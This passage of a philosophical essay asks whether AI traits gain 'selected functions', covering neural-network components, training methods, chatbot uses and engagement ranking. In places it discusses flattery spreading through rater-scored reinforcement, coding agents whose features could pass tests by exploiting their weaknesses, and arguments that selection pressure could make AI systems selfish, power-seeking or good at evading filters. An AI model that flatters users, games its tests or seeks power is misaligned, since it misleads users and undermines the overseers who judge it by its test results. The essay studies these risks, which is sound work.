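(Swish(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂,

where *V* is a third table and ⊗ means multiplying the numbers pair by pair. He made the new layers narrower so that both versions had the same number of parameters, and trained the networks to fill in missing stretches of text. The standard layer ended with an error of 1.677 on text the network hadn't seen, and SwiGLU with 1.636. This measure is logarithmic, and the difference means that the network was, roughly speaking, choosing among 4 per cent fewer possibilities each time. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence".

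Google later used SwiGLU in its PaLM model, and Meta used it in Llama. Some developers may have copied it along with the rest of a successful design, so its popularity alone doesn't prove that they selected it for its effect. But Narang, Chung, Tay and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). Most made little difference, but layers like Shazeer's were among those that helped, so the improvement was evidently not an accident of one experiment.

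Shazeer was in much the same position as Goodyear. He wanted a lower error and knew from comparing networks with and without the new layer that it produced one, but he didn't know how. Eaton observes that makers usually do the selecting themselves, so they know which effect they are selecting for. This is especially true of engineers who test one component at a time. Shazeer knew which change had lowered the error, whereas a Hadza bow-maker may not know which features make his bow good.

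Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, is a less straightforward case because its inventors did offer an explanation. During training, it rescales a layer's inputs so that they have an average of zero and a standard spread across each batch of examples. The network then learns a new scale and average. In one test, an image classifier with batch normalization matched its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy thought the method worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs as the layers before it learn.

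Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues disputed that batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs stable in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). After the normalization, they added random noise whose average and spread kept changing, so that the layers' inputs shifted more than in an ordinary network. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with undisturbed batch normalization, and better than one without batch normalization. They proposed that the method makes the error change more smoothly as the parameters change, so that each training step can be larger and more reliable.

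Developers copied batch normalization because networks trained faster with it, and they kept using it after Santurkar and colleagues challenged the explanation that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift. That reduction was only supposed to be a means to faster training, so faster training was both the intended and the selected function. If we define the intended function as the reduction itself, the case looks like a mistake about the effect. Unlike these developers, someone who buys an amulet against the evil eye may well lose interest on learning that there is no evil eye.

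A more recent case concerns attention, the part of a transformer that lets each piece of text draw information from earlier pieces. Developers had long built various kinds of network with gates, which multiply a signal by a number between zero and one. Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) that earlier work had rarely examined what the gates did. They compared more than 30 variants, using models with up to 15 billion parameters and a dataset of 3.5 trillion pieces of text. Adding a gate directly after the attention calculation consistently improved performance and made training more stable.

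Many transformers are known to direct a large share of their attention to the first piece of a text, even when it contains little information. In the experiments, this share averaged 46.7 per cent without the gate and 4.8 per cent with it. Anyone who added a gate before 2025 simply because it improved the scores could have caused this change without noticing it. But the change would be a selected function of the gate only if it was part of the reason the scores improved.

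An earlier design, Switch Heads, comes closer to separating the two functions. It uses a gate to choose which of several alternative components, called experts, should process the text. Qiu and colleagues found that much of the improvement remained with only one expert, when the gate had nothing to choose between. The gate apparently helped by scaling the signal. If developers had kept the gate because it improved performance, but believed that the choice of experts was responsible, scaling the signal would have been a selected function they didn't intend, though they did intend the better performance.

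Such cases are probably uncommon among components that engineers add by hand, because engineers can learn what effect a component has from a careful comparison, even when they don't learn why it has that effect. But a tendency such as agreeableness can raise a model's ratings without anyone testing it separately.

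## Co-opted functions

The effect that explains why people keep a thing can change while the thing itself stays much the same. This also happens in nature, and *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) argues that biologists overlooked it partly because they had no good name for it.

### Adaptations, exaptations and by-products

In Gould and Vrba's terms, an adaptation is a feature that natural selection built for its current role. An exaptation is also useful now, but it arose for some other reason and took on its current role later. It may have started as an adaptation for a different role or as a by-product of something else.

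Darwin gave an example of a useful by-product. The bones of a young mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles also have unfused skulls, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Darwin concluded that the gaps come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals took advantage of them. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, Gould makes the same point about church spandrels, the tapering spaces left over beside an arch. These spaces are a by-product of building arches, though they hold pictures of the evangelists very well.

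A feature can change roles several times. On one hypothesis, which Gould and Vrba use without endorsing it, feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and only later did feathers serve for flight. The African black heron also uses its wings to shade shallow water, which lets it see fish. Its wings are no different from those of related species that don't hunt this way, but the habit of spreading them seems to be inherited. Gould and Vrba call changes that improve an old feature in its new role, such as this habit, secondary adaptations.

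Gould and Vrba warn against inferring a feature's origin from its present use. Female spotted hyenas have enlarged genitals that look like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. The zoologist Hans Kruuk inferred that the females' enlarged genitals evolved for this greeting. But the enlargement could be a by-product of the high levels of male hormones that may make females large and dominant. A 1979 study found as much of these hormones in females' blood as in males'. Gould and Vrba admit that this doesn't settle the matter, since selection for the greeting could itself have raised the hormone levels.

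### When a new use becomes a function

Gould and Vrba reserve the word "function" for adaptations and say that exaptations have only "effects". Eaton adopts their term "exaptation" without this restriction. She says that breeders exapted the Basset Hound's scent-trapping ears, whose proper function is now to look cute.

Gould and Vrba ask what built the ears, while Eaton asks what has maintained them. Eaton's usage is better here because recent history matters more than origin for selected functions. However, a new use becomes a selected function only when the new effect begins to explain why people keep or copy the feature. The economic historian Joel Mokyr includes this condition in his account of exaptation in technology. Dew (2007), in *Pre-adaptation, exaptation and technology speciation*, quotes him as saying that a technique first selected for one trait "owes its later success and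 survival to another trait".

Many new uses never become selected functions. Larson, Stephens and colleagues report in *Exapting Exaptation* that when tractors replaced horses on French farms in the 1960s, people used the discarded horseshoes to fasten gates. The farmers intended this use, but it was not a selected function, because blacksmiths would have made just as many horseshoes if every farmer had bought a latch instead.

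The cigarette-lighter socket in cars does meet the condition. Eaton notes that it now serves mainly as a power outlet for portable devices, and that the lighter is typically an optional extra. Carmakers would have little reason to fit the socket if nobody plugged anything into it. The lighter explains the socket's original shape, since an engineer designing a power outlet from scratch would be unlikely to choose a wide metal tube. But carmakers probably keep that shape now because drivers own plugs that fit it.

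The main function of Edison's phonograph changed twice. In 1877 he expected people to use it for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying, among other things. Playing music was almost an afterthought, and he still resisted it when he entered the phonograph business a decade later. Music was therefore a minor intended use until sales made it the main reason for making the machine. Manufacturers then kept the drives, arms and pickups that served it best. Eaton thinks the function shifted again after digital recordings arrived, when the main buyers became disc jockeys and people who prefer the sound of vinyl. In 1979 the Japanese manufacturer Technics added a sliding speed control to its SL-1200 turntable after its engineers had seen how disc jockeys used the earlier model. This secondary adaptation is evidence of the shift, since such adaptations are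 among the best signs that a new use has started to shape a product.

The glue on Post-it notes was invented before anyone had a use for it. According to 3M's history, its chemist Spencer Silver was looking for stronger adhesives in 1968 when he made one that stuck lightly and peeled off again. For several years nobody found a good product for it. The glue fits what the biologist Sydney Brenner, in a distinction Dew borrows, calls junk, which is rubbish we keep, as opposed to garbage, which we throw away. In 1974 Silver's colleague Art Fry, whose bookmarks kept falling out of his hymn book, thought of putting the glue on paper. Peeling off cleanly then became an intended function of the glue. It became a selected function once 3M was making the notes because people bought them, which they did in large numbers only after the company gave away samples. A co-opted feature can therefore get its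 intended function before its selected one, as the glue did. With Kleenex, by contrast, customers were already using the tissues as handkerchiefs before the company advertised them that way.

### Counting new uses of drugs

Examples like glue and gramophones don't show how common such changes are. Andriani, Ali and Mastrogiorgio tried to count them in medicine, where good records exist, in *Measuring exaptation and its impact on innovation, search and problem-solving* (2017). Regulators in the United States approve a drug for stated uses, and doctors may then prescribe it for others.

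Their first example is a cake pan. If a designer only imagines throwing one as a toy, or redesigns it as a flying disc that never goes on sale, they would not count this as exaptation. They would count it if shops sold cake pans as flying discs or sold the redesigned disc. They are unsure about children who throw cake pans at each other. They look for a change in demand rather than anyone's intention, which they consider too hard to measure.

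They studied 83 new drugs approved between 1998 and 2000, and used a commercial database to find the 430 further uses that had appeared by 2013. They located each drug's original and later uses on a standard classification of diseases, and counted a later use as a possible exaptation if it fell in a different class or subclass from the original use. They excluded 26 uses that scientific papers had mentioned before the drug entered the market. Because the classification can be misleading, two coders also compared each pair of uses directly, looking at how the drug works in the body. The coders rejected 62 uses that had counted as possible exaptations under the classification, and added 20 that had not.

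By the coders' stricter standard, 179 of the later uses (about 42 per cent) were exaptations. Forty-six drugs had no exaptations, while one had 45. About 95 per cent of the few later uses that provided a new or radically better treatment for a neglected disease were exaptations. In *Functional diversification and exaptation*, Andriani and Cattani (2022) again found that new uses of drugs were partly exaptations and partly extensions of the old use.

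The figure of 42 per cent is a share of new uses, not of new functions. Andriani and colleagues want to measure demand, but the database lists uses based on published evidence, not sales. A use known only to a few specialists may not affect whether the manufacturer keeps producing the drug. Thalidomide, the most extreme case in their sample, is a clearer example of a new function. It went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and was withdrawn after it caused severe malformations in unborn children. In 1964 the doctor Jacob Sheskin gave it as a sedative to a patient with a painful complication of leprosy, and the complication disappeared. Nobody would have brought thalidomide back as a sedative, so its effect on this disease helps explain why anyone makes it today.

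Patents offer another way to measure exaptation. *Innovation beyond intention* (2024) compares each patent with the earlier patents it builds on and looks for changes in content and field of application. This method can find reuse in many more industries but gives even less information about why a technology survived.

### Stretching a biological term

Biologists themselves have made little use of the word "exaptation". Larson and colleagues found that between 1997 and 2012 it became rarer in evolutionary biology, relative to "adaptation". They think the problem is that almost every trait developed from an earlier version that did something else, so nearly all adaptations are also exaptations. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), from Why Evolution Is True, argues similarly that a penguin's flipper is a modified wing, and that a change from flying to swimming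 needs no special vocabulary. *Exaptation Revisited* instead accuses some researchers of hijacking the word for a kind of adaptation with a "designed" function, which is what Gould and Vrba wanted to contrast it with.

In technology, unlike in biology, people can foresee a new use for a thing and modify it to suit. Larson and colleagues think this makes the original and new functions easier to tell apart. They therefore propose reserving "exaptation" for deliberate changes of function and calling every result of blind selection an adaptation, in culture as well as in nature.

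This would make the word precise but exclude the cases that matter most for unintended functions. Larson and colleagues mention one such case, in which some grammatical features lose their use as a language changes, and speakers may go on applying them inconsistently for generations until they come to mark some new distinction. Because nobody plans this, it would be an adaptation under the proposed rule, although it is closer to what Gould and Vrba described than the microwave oven is. The label does not affect whether the feature has a new selected function. Deliberate reuse, however, does change how intended and selected functions are related, because a company that redesigns a product for a new use intends the same effect for which it will then keep the product.

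### Graphics processors

A graphics processor is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers developed it to draw the moving images in video games. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which also takes many simple calculations, so the chips suited that too. Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) that a graphics processor could train certain networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Three years later, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained an image classifier for five to six days on two Nvidia cards sold for gaming. The classifier won a well-known competition with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

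At that point, training networks was only a use of those cards, which gamers were buying anyway. Whether Nvidia already intended this use depends on how broadly we describe its intention. In 2007 it had released CUDA, software for running general calculations on its chips, and training a network is a general calculation. But it did not design its gaming cards with neural networks in mind.

In 2017 Nvidia introduced the V100, a processor with special units for multiplying small tables of numbers, which it designed for neural networks. These units are a secondary adaptation, much like the speed control on the turntable. According to Nvidia's description of its H100 processor (2022), only two of the chip's 66 groups of processing units can run graphics programs. Training and running networks is now both the intended function of such chips and the effect that explains why Nvidia keeps developing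 them. Gaming cards are still made for games, but they now also contain the units for neural networks, which Nvidia uses to sharpen the picture.

### From text prediction to assistants

For decades, engineers used programs that predict text mainly as parts of other systems, such as speech recognisers, where they helped choose the likelier of two similar-sounding phrases. Larger networks could do more with the same skill. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a news article followed by "TL;DR:", an abbreviation that people online put before a summary. The network continued with a crude summary. Its training had rewarded only prediction, so the ability to summarise was a by-product, though the researchers were looking for abilities of this kind.

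Anthropic's researchers then turned a text predictor into an assistant without changing its parameters. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message, and the network continued the pattern by replying as such an assistant would. As with the heron's wings, an existing structure served a new purpose without being modified.

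OpenAI then modified the co-opted trait by fine-tuning its models on example replies and human ratings, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Raters preferred the replies of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By then, assisting people was plainly an intended function of the models.

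The new use has since affected pretraining as well. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained small networks on different mixtures of text to predict which mixture would produce the best large model. The final mixture was about a quarter mathematics and reasoning and a sixth computer code, far more of each than a typical sample of the web contains. The algorithm still rewards text prediction during this first stage of training, but developers who make such choices now keep the stage because it helps produce good assistants. They would presumably replace it if something else worked better.

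### Advice and companionship

People also use the finished assistant for their own purposes. The best data on this come from the companies, which can see the conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice, accounted for about 28 per cent of messages. That category also includes questions about health, fitness and self-care, which made up 5.7 per cent of all messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 per cent, and games and role play 0.4 per cent.

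Anthropic found something similar in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025). Emotional conversations, including coaching and relationship advice, were 2.9 per cent of the total, and companionship and role play together were less than 0.5 per cent. But Marc Zao-Sanders, writing in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. He relied largely on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe a moving conversation than a routine task, so the companies' figures are better evidence of frequency. Still, those figures cover only two products, are more than a year old, and depend on how a classifier labels a message. Even 1.9 per cent of the roughly 18 billion messages that ChatGPT's users were sending each week by July 2025 is over 300 million.

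Giving health advice is now an intended function of GPT-5, not only a use people make of it. When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, it described health as one of ChatGPT's most common uses and said it had improved the model's answers there. It had already published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations that it scores by criteria written by doctors. If OpenAI uses such scores to choose between candidate models, giving health advice is also becoming a selected function, though an announcement is weaker evidence of this than a record of the choice would be.

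Companionship is harder to classify. It is the intended function of apps sold as artificial friends, but for general assistants it began as something users did. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would test future models for replies that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot. Companionship has thus begun to shape later versions, but here the company is trying to limit one of its effects. Similarly, when a city fits metal studs to a ledge to deter skateboarders, skateboarding influences the ledge's design without becoming its function. A new effect becomes a selected function only if people keep or copy the feature because of that effect.

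OpenAI withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying users who objected. In January 2026, the company said that some of these users had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Warmth had evidently become a reason to keep one model and adjust its successors. This doesn't show that companionship had also become a reason, because OpenAI's explanation doesn't separate users who wanted company from those who wanted help with a task, such as writing a cover letter, and who may also prefer a friendly reply.

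## Selection in the making of AI models

A trait has a selected function only if it persisted or spread because of an effect it had. A chat model goes through several steps before it reaches users, and this condition may hold at only some of them. At each step, we can ask what varies, what persists or spreads, and which effect determines this. We can also ask whether the variants form a population whose members affect one another's chances, as Garson requires.

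| Step | What varies | What stays or spreads | Deciding effect | Population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient updates in pretraining | The network's parameters, from one update to the next | Settings that later updates leave in place or strengthen | Fewer errors in predicting text | No, only one network |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled replies | Replies to the same message | The tendency to give replies of that kind | A higher score from the reward model or an automatic check | Partly: replies compete for probability, but one network writes them all |
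| Choice among candidate versions | Finished models and the methods behind them | The released version, and whatever its successors reuse | Test results, users' ratings, return rate or cost | Yes, but often a very small one |
| Choice by users and buyers | Competing products | Products that people keep using, and features that rivals imitate | Whatever makes people stay or pay | Yes |
| Reuse of model outputs as training data | Texts that models have written | Texts that pass a filter or that people post online, and the habits that later models learn from them | A filter's score, or whatever made people share the text | Yes, of texts |

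At each step, a trait can acquire a selected function only from the effect that decides what survives. A reward model that predicts raters' preferences scores a single reply, without data on whether the user later returns. Training on its scores could therefore give flattery the selected function of pleasing raters, but not that of bringing users back. Flattery could acquire the second function only if users' return affected what survives, as it does when a company runs an A/B test on the return rate or loses customers to a rival.

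### Reinforcement and the replicator rule

Reinforcement learning resembles selection more obviously than pretraining does. The network writes several replies to a message, and those with higher scores become more likely in future. Biologists describe the spread of successful types with a simple formula, the replicator rule:

p′ = p × r / mean r

Here p is a type's current share of the population, r is its rate of reproduction, and p′ is its share in the next generation. The mean is weighted by each type's share. For a chat model, p can be the probability of a reply and r its rating.

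Suppose a network gives reply A or reply B with a probability of 0.5 each, and raters score A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. Each round multiplies a reply's probability by its score divided by the mean score. The mean starts at 0.5, so A moves to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.60 and B to 0.40. Because A is now more common, the mean rises to 0.52, and the next round moves A to about 0.69 and B to about 0.31. After ten rounds A has a probability of about 0.98, although raters scored it only slightly higher than B in every round.

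The same rule can spread a trait that raters don't care about. Suppose they give 0.6 to every correct reply and 0.4 to every wrong one, and ignore compliments. But the network happens to pay more compliments when it is right:

| Reply | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with a compliment | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Correct, without one | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, with a compliment | 0.10 | 0.08 |
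| Wrong, without one | 0.40 | 0.32 |

The share of replies with a compliment rose from 50 to 56 per cent. As with the green balls in Sober's toy, there was selection of compliments but selection for correctness. This is clear from the correct replies, four out of five of which contained a compliment both before and after. If raters had also liked compliments, that proportion would have risen.

Developers don't use the replicator rule itself. They use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters in whichever direction raises the average score fastest. ("Policy" is the technical term for the probabilities with which a network gives its various replies.) In the simplest case, each reply has a single parameter θ, and its probability is e^θ divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the replies. The average update is then

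change in θ = α × p × (r − mean r),

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Replies that score above the mean gain and the others lose. A variant called the natural policy gradient leaves out the factor p. For small steps, it changes each probability by about α × p × (r − mean r). The replicator rule changes it by p × (r − mean r) / mean r, which has the same form.

The ordinary policy gradient spreads a rare reply much more slowly than the replicator rule. If A starts with a probability of 0.01 and has the same ratings as before, the replicator rule raises that probability to about 0.015 in one round. The ordinary policy gradient, with a learning rate of 1, raises it only to about 0.01004. A kind of reply that raters would prefer can therefore stay rare because the network hardly ever produces it.

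Training a real chat model resembles reproduction even less. A reply has no parameter of its own and leaves no offspring. All replies depend on the same network, so rewarding compliments about poems may also produce more compliments about business plans. Developers also usually penalise the network for moving far from its starting point, which can stop the best-rated reply from replacing all the others.

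None of this prevents reinforcement from giving a trait a selected function. A trait is a tendency, and training strengthens a tendency because replies that showed it scored well. Some methods also provide the interaction that Garson asks for. The network writes a group of replies to one message, and the method compares each reply's score with the group's average. A reply that scores 0.6 becomes more likely if the average is 0.5 and less likely if the average is 0.7, so its success depends on the other replies.

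### Whether gradient descent selects anything

Pretraining uses gradient descent, an algorithm that calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error, then moves each one in the direction that reduces it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe such methods as making small changes and checking whether they would have improved the score. The words "would have" matter because the algorithm doesn't need to build the alternative models.

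For example, suppose a network has one parameter, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². If *w* is 2, the error is 1. An engineer working by trial and error might build one version with *w* at 1.8 and another with *w* at 2.2, find errors of 1.44 and 0.64, and keep the second. Gradient descent instead calculates the slope of the error at 2, which is −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it then changes *w* to 2.2 without producing a version at 1.8.

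Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that learning can still give features functions. He follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning from feedback, like natural selection, can stabilise a feature because of its effects. Butlin says that a population under natural selection and a single system that learns both take inputs from an environment and produce outputs that affect it, and that feedback then determines which of their features last. He admits that the analogy is imperfect.

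One of Butlin's examples is AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained. Pictures of pandas may produce a certain pattern of activity in the network. Training tends to preserve the combinations of parameters through which this pattern leads to the answer "panda". On his account, the function of these combinations is to produce that answer, because that effect stabilised them.

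Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They call training "a form of artificial selection" in which parameter settings that reduce error tend to last. They acknowledge that biological mutations are random, whereas training moves the parameters towards lower error. But they don't think this difference matters to function, because both processes create a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

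A better reason is that selection theories don't require variants to arise at random, as dog breeding shows. Variants produced by directed changes can still have selected functions, as long as something then keeps or copies them because of their effects. The presence of a goal is a weaker reason, since an engineer who builds one machine from a plan also has a goal but hasn't selected anything.

Others object that gradient descent has no pool of candidates. Each update turns one network into a slightly different one, without any competition or rejection. A defender could say that the algorithm selects among all the small steps it might have taken, but the steps it didn't take never competed with the one it did. Similarly, an engineer who calculates the best thickness for a beam hasn't selected it from a population of beams.

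This objection seems right about a single update. When an update first creates a useful feature, the feature hasn't done anything yet, so its past effects can't explain why it is there. The objection is less convincing for a feature that survives thousands of further updates. Once the panda pattern helps AlexNet answer correctly, weakening it would raise the error on pictures of pandas, and later updates tend to reverse any such change. Many developers also shrink all the parameters slightly at every step, so useless settings fade, while useful ones recover because they reduce the error. In that case, the pattern's past performance helps explain why it is still there.

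Competing methods can also exist inside a single network. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network to do modular addition, the kind in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised the examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. With much more training, it developed a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a while the network had both ways of getting the same results, and then it lost the memorised answers.

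Persistence alone would be too weak a test of function. Some layers replace negative results with zero, and a unit in such a layer can end up with a negative result for every input, so its output is always zero. Small changes to its parameters then no longer affect the error, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Engineers call this a dead unit. Its zero output keeps it dead, much as the gas from Boorse's hose keeps the hose leaking, but preventing its own repair is not the unit's function.

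Butlin can exclude the dead unit because it didn't survive by bringing about the right kind of feedback. Following Shea, he counts learning from feedback as one of the processes that give rise to functions, because it can build complex systems that achieve their results reliably. He doesn't derive this restriction from a general theory of function. The restriction is sensible, but it won't satisfy someone who wants a single principle that covers both hoses and networks.

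Even if gradient descent doesn't select, Millikan's second condition can still give parameter settings a function. The training algorithm is a device with the function of reducing error, and it does this by producing settings of the parameters. Those settings therefore have a derived function of reducing error, even if they never competed with alternatives. A dead unit would then be failing to perform its function, which is close to how engineers talk about it. But the settings get this function from the algorithm's purpose, so a setting would have it even if it had never reduced any error.

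The dispute matters less for agreeableness than for features that only pretraining shapes, because the later steps also shape agreeableness, and in those steps the alternatives really exist.

### Trial and error with one network

Some training methods do try out their variants. In neuroevolution, which borrows its name from biology, a program makes random changes to a network and keeps some of them. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a very simple version. It works as follows:

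1. Add a small random number to every parameter.
2. Compare the new network's error with the old one's.
3. If the error has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen by an amount ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old network.

A larger β makes the method stricter. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, as the random changes become very small, each parameter *x* follows the equation

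d*x*/d*t* = −(βσ²/2) × ∂U/∂*x* + random noise,

where *t* counts the trials, U is the error and σ is the typical size of the random changes. Apart from the noise, this is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, and the noise cancels out when we average over many separate runs. If the method rejects every change that increases the error, the average path still follows the slope downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. In simulations the match also held for changes of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

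The proof makes it harder to treat the two methods as entirely different. If keeping a helpful mutation can give a setting a function, it would be odd to say the same setting has no function merely because an algorithm calculated the change, when it could have arisen by chance.

But two processes can have the same average result and different histories, and on a selection theory, history determines function. Butlin draws a similar distinction between a network that learned by reinforcement to get rewards over a series of moves and a second network that learned only to imitate the first. The two might behave identically, but he counts only the first as an agent, because only its training responded to the results of its moves. Someone could likewise accept the proof and still hold that only neuroevolution involves selection, since only neuroevolution builds and rejects variants.

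The proof doesn't supply the missing population either, because the method alters a single network, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs no others. A philosopher who thinks functions require a population should therefore reject both this simple version of neuroevolution and gradient descent as sources of functions. The correspondence doesn't extend to more complicated versions, such as those that also change how a network's units are connected.

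The equation also shows that some changes survive without being selected for anything. If a parameter has no influence on the error, ∂U/∂*x* is zero and only the noise remains. The method keeps many of the random changes to that parameter because they occur together with helpful changes to others.

### Candidates, customers and copied text

Alternatives clearly exist after training. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses an automated example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. It picks one, has a language model produce a modified version, and tests the new agent on sets of programming problems. Agents that score well are more likely to be picked for further modification.

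This process meets the requirements of even a strict selection theory of artifacts. If later agents have a feature because it helped earlier agents pass the tests, its selected function is to help agents pass those tests. Whether it also has the function of producing good software depends on whether the earlier agents passed by producing good software, since a feature that exploited a weakness in the tests would spread just as easily.

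A company that chooses between finished chat models has few candidates, which makes it hard to establish that a trait was selected for. Suppose it compares two versions that differ in accuracy, speed, warmth and reply length, and releases the warmer one. It is impossible to tell from this choice alone which difference was decisive, unless someone recorded the reason or tested the differences separately. If the company repeatedly chooses the warmer version over several releases while the other differences vary, warmth is more likely to be part of the explanation.

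Users and buyers also choose whole products, and perhaps neither they nor the company knows which trait decided the choice. Rivals may then imitate whatever they think made a product succeed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that such borrowing mixes lines of descent, which makes technology less like a typical case of Darwinian evolution. Traits can still have selected functions despite this borrowing, just as fork makers could copy each other's tines without changing what the tines were for.

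Model outputs can pass on traits more directly. In one common method, a model writes several replies to each message, a program keeps the reply with the highest score, and developers train the next network to imitate it. This comes close to meeting Millikan's first condition, since later replies reproduce features of earlier ones because the earlier ones scored well. If developers reuse the outputs without filtering them, there is copying but no selection. The new model might use certain phrases often simply because the old one did.

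People tend to post conversations with AI models that amused or alarmed them, and a later model may learn from the pages where those conversations appear. This process spreads the traits that make a reply worth posting, which may have little to do with what made it useful to the person who first received it.

### Selfish machines and domesticated ones

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks took the comparison with evolution much further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). According to Boudry and Friederich, he starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some are more successful than others, and developers keep or copy some of their features.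 He expects competition to make advanced systems selfish and eager for power.

Boudry and Friederich reply that we can predict little about what selection will produce from the fact that these minimal conditions are met. Engineers can foresee some effects of a change, and they may replace a whole design at once instead of altering it gradually. They can also choose which traits to favour, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication, where people may breed animals for obedience and against aggression. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

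Both sides accept that developers keep and copy features of AI systems because of their effects. That is enough to give those features selected functions, however their dispute is resolved. The Basset Hound's ears show that domestication can give a trait a selected function, whether or not breeding counts as natural selection.

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels revived the debate in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without such control. Boudry, who responded to the paper, quotes their warning that selection acts on AI at several stages: even if the firms that make a model select for docility, "downstream platforms may select for engagement,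 virality, or evasion of filters".

Boudry answers that people are still doing the breeding. He compares a platform that favours addictive AI to a tobacco company that designs an addictive cigarette, and traces the harm in both cases to human intentions such as making a profit. This is a good answer when the platform's operators know which trait they are favouring, but it doesn't cover operators who keep the version with the highest return rate without knowing which trait brings people back.

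Human choice can cause a trait that no human meant to produce, and Boudry's own description of breeding allows for this. He says that medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless, often unconscious decisions by thousands of people. He also says that the pressure to make AI obedient and helpful has gone so far that AI can be annoyingly sycophantic, which presumably nobody requested.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds a reason to expect such results. It argues that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper is concerned with safety, but the same limitation applies to ordinary traits. Someone who chooses a model by its test results preserves whatever produced them, including things the tests were never designed to detect.

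Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the contrast between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say that regulators can't apply it without a measurable threshold for how evolvable a system is. A claim about selected function requires a different measurement, of how much the trait itself affected what people kept or copied. A system could be highly evolvable even if a particular trait had never affected which versions survived, and a company could breed its models under tight control and still keep one because of a trait nobody had noticed.

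## Engagement in recommender systems

A recommender system is software that ranks videos, posts or products for each user. Social media companies spent years testing versions of these systems, keeping some and discarding others, before chat models went on sale. Leaks, lawsuits and independent experiments have made some of the results public, so recommenders are useful for studying effects that selection favoured but nobody intended.

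### Ranking by predicted engagement

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read. The system first narrows them to a shorter list, and a neural network then predicts how likely the user is to take various actions on each post, such as liking it or replying to it. The score of a post is a weighted sum of these predictions:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the predicted probability of an action and each *w* is the weight the company gives that action. The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. "Engagement" is the general name for the actions. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds in April 2023, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long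 someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

In the ranking weights Twitter published that month, a like counted for 0.5 and a reply for 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a photo of a garden and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. An insult aimed at a politician, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, scores 0.425 and ranks above the photo. Because the formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight, it can promote insults even if nobody at the company wanted more of them.

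### Two places where selection acts

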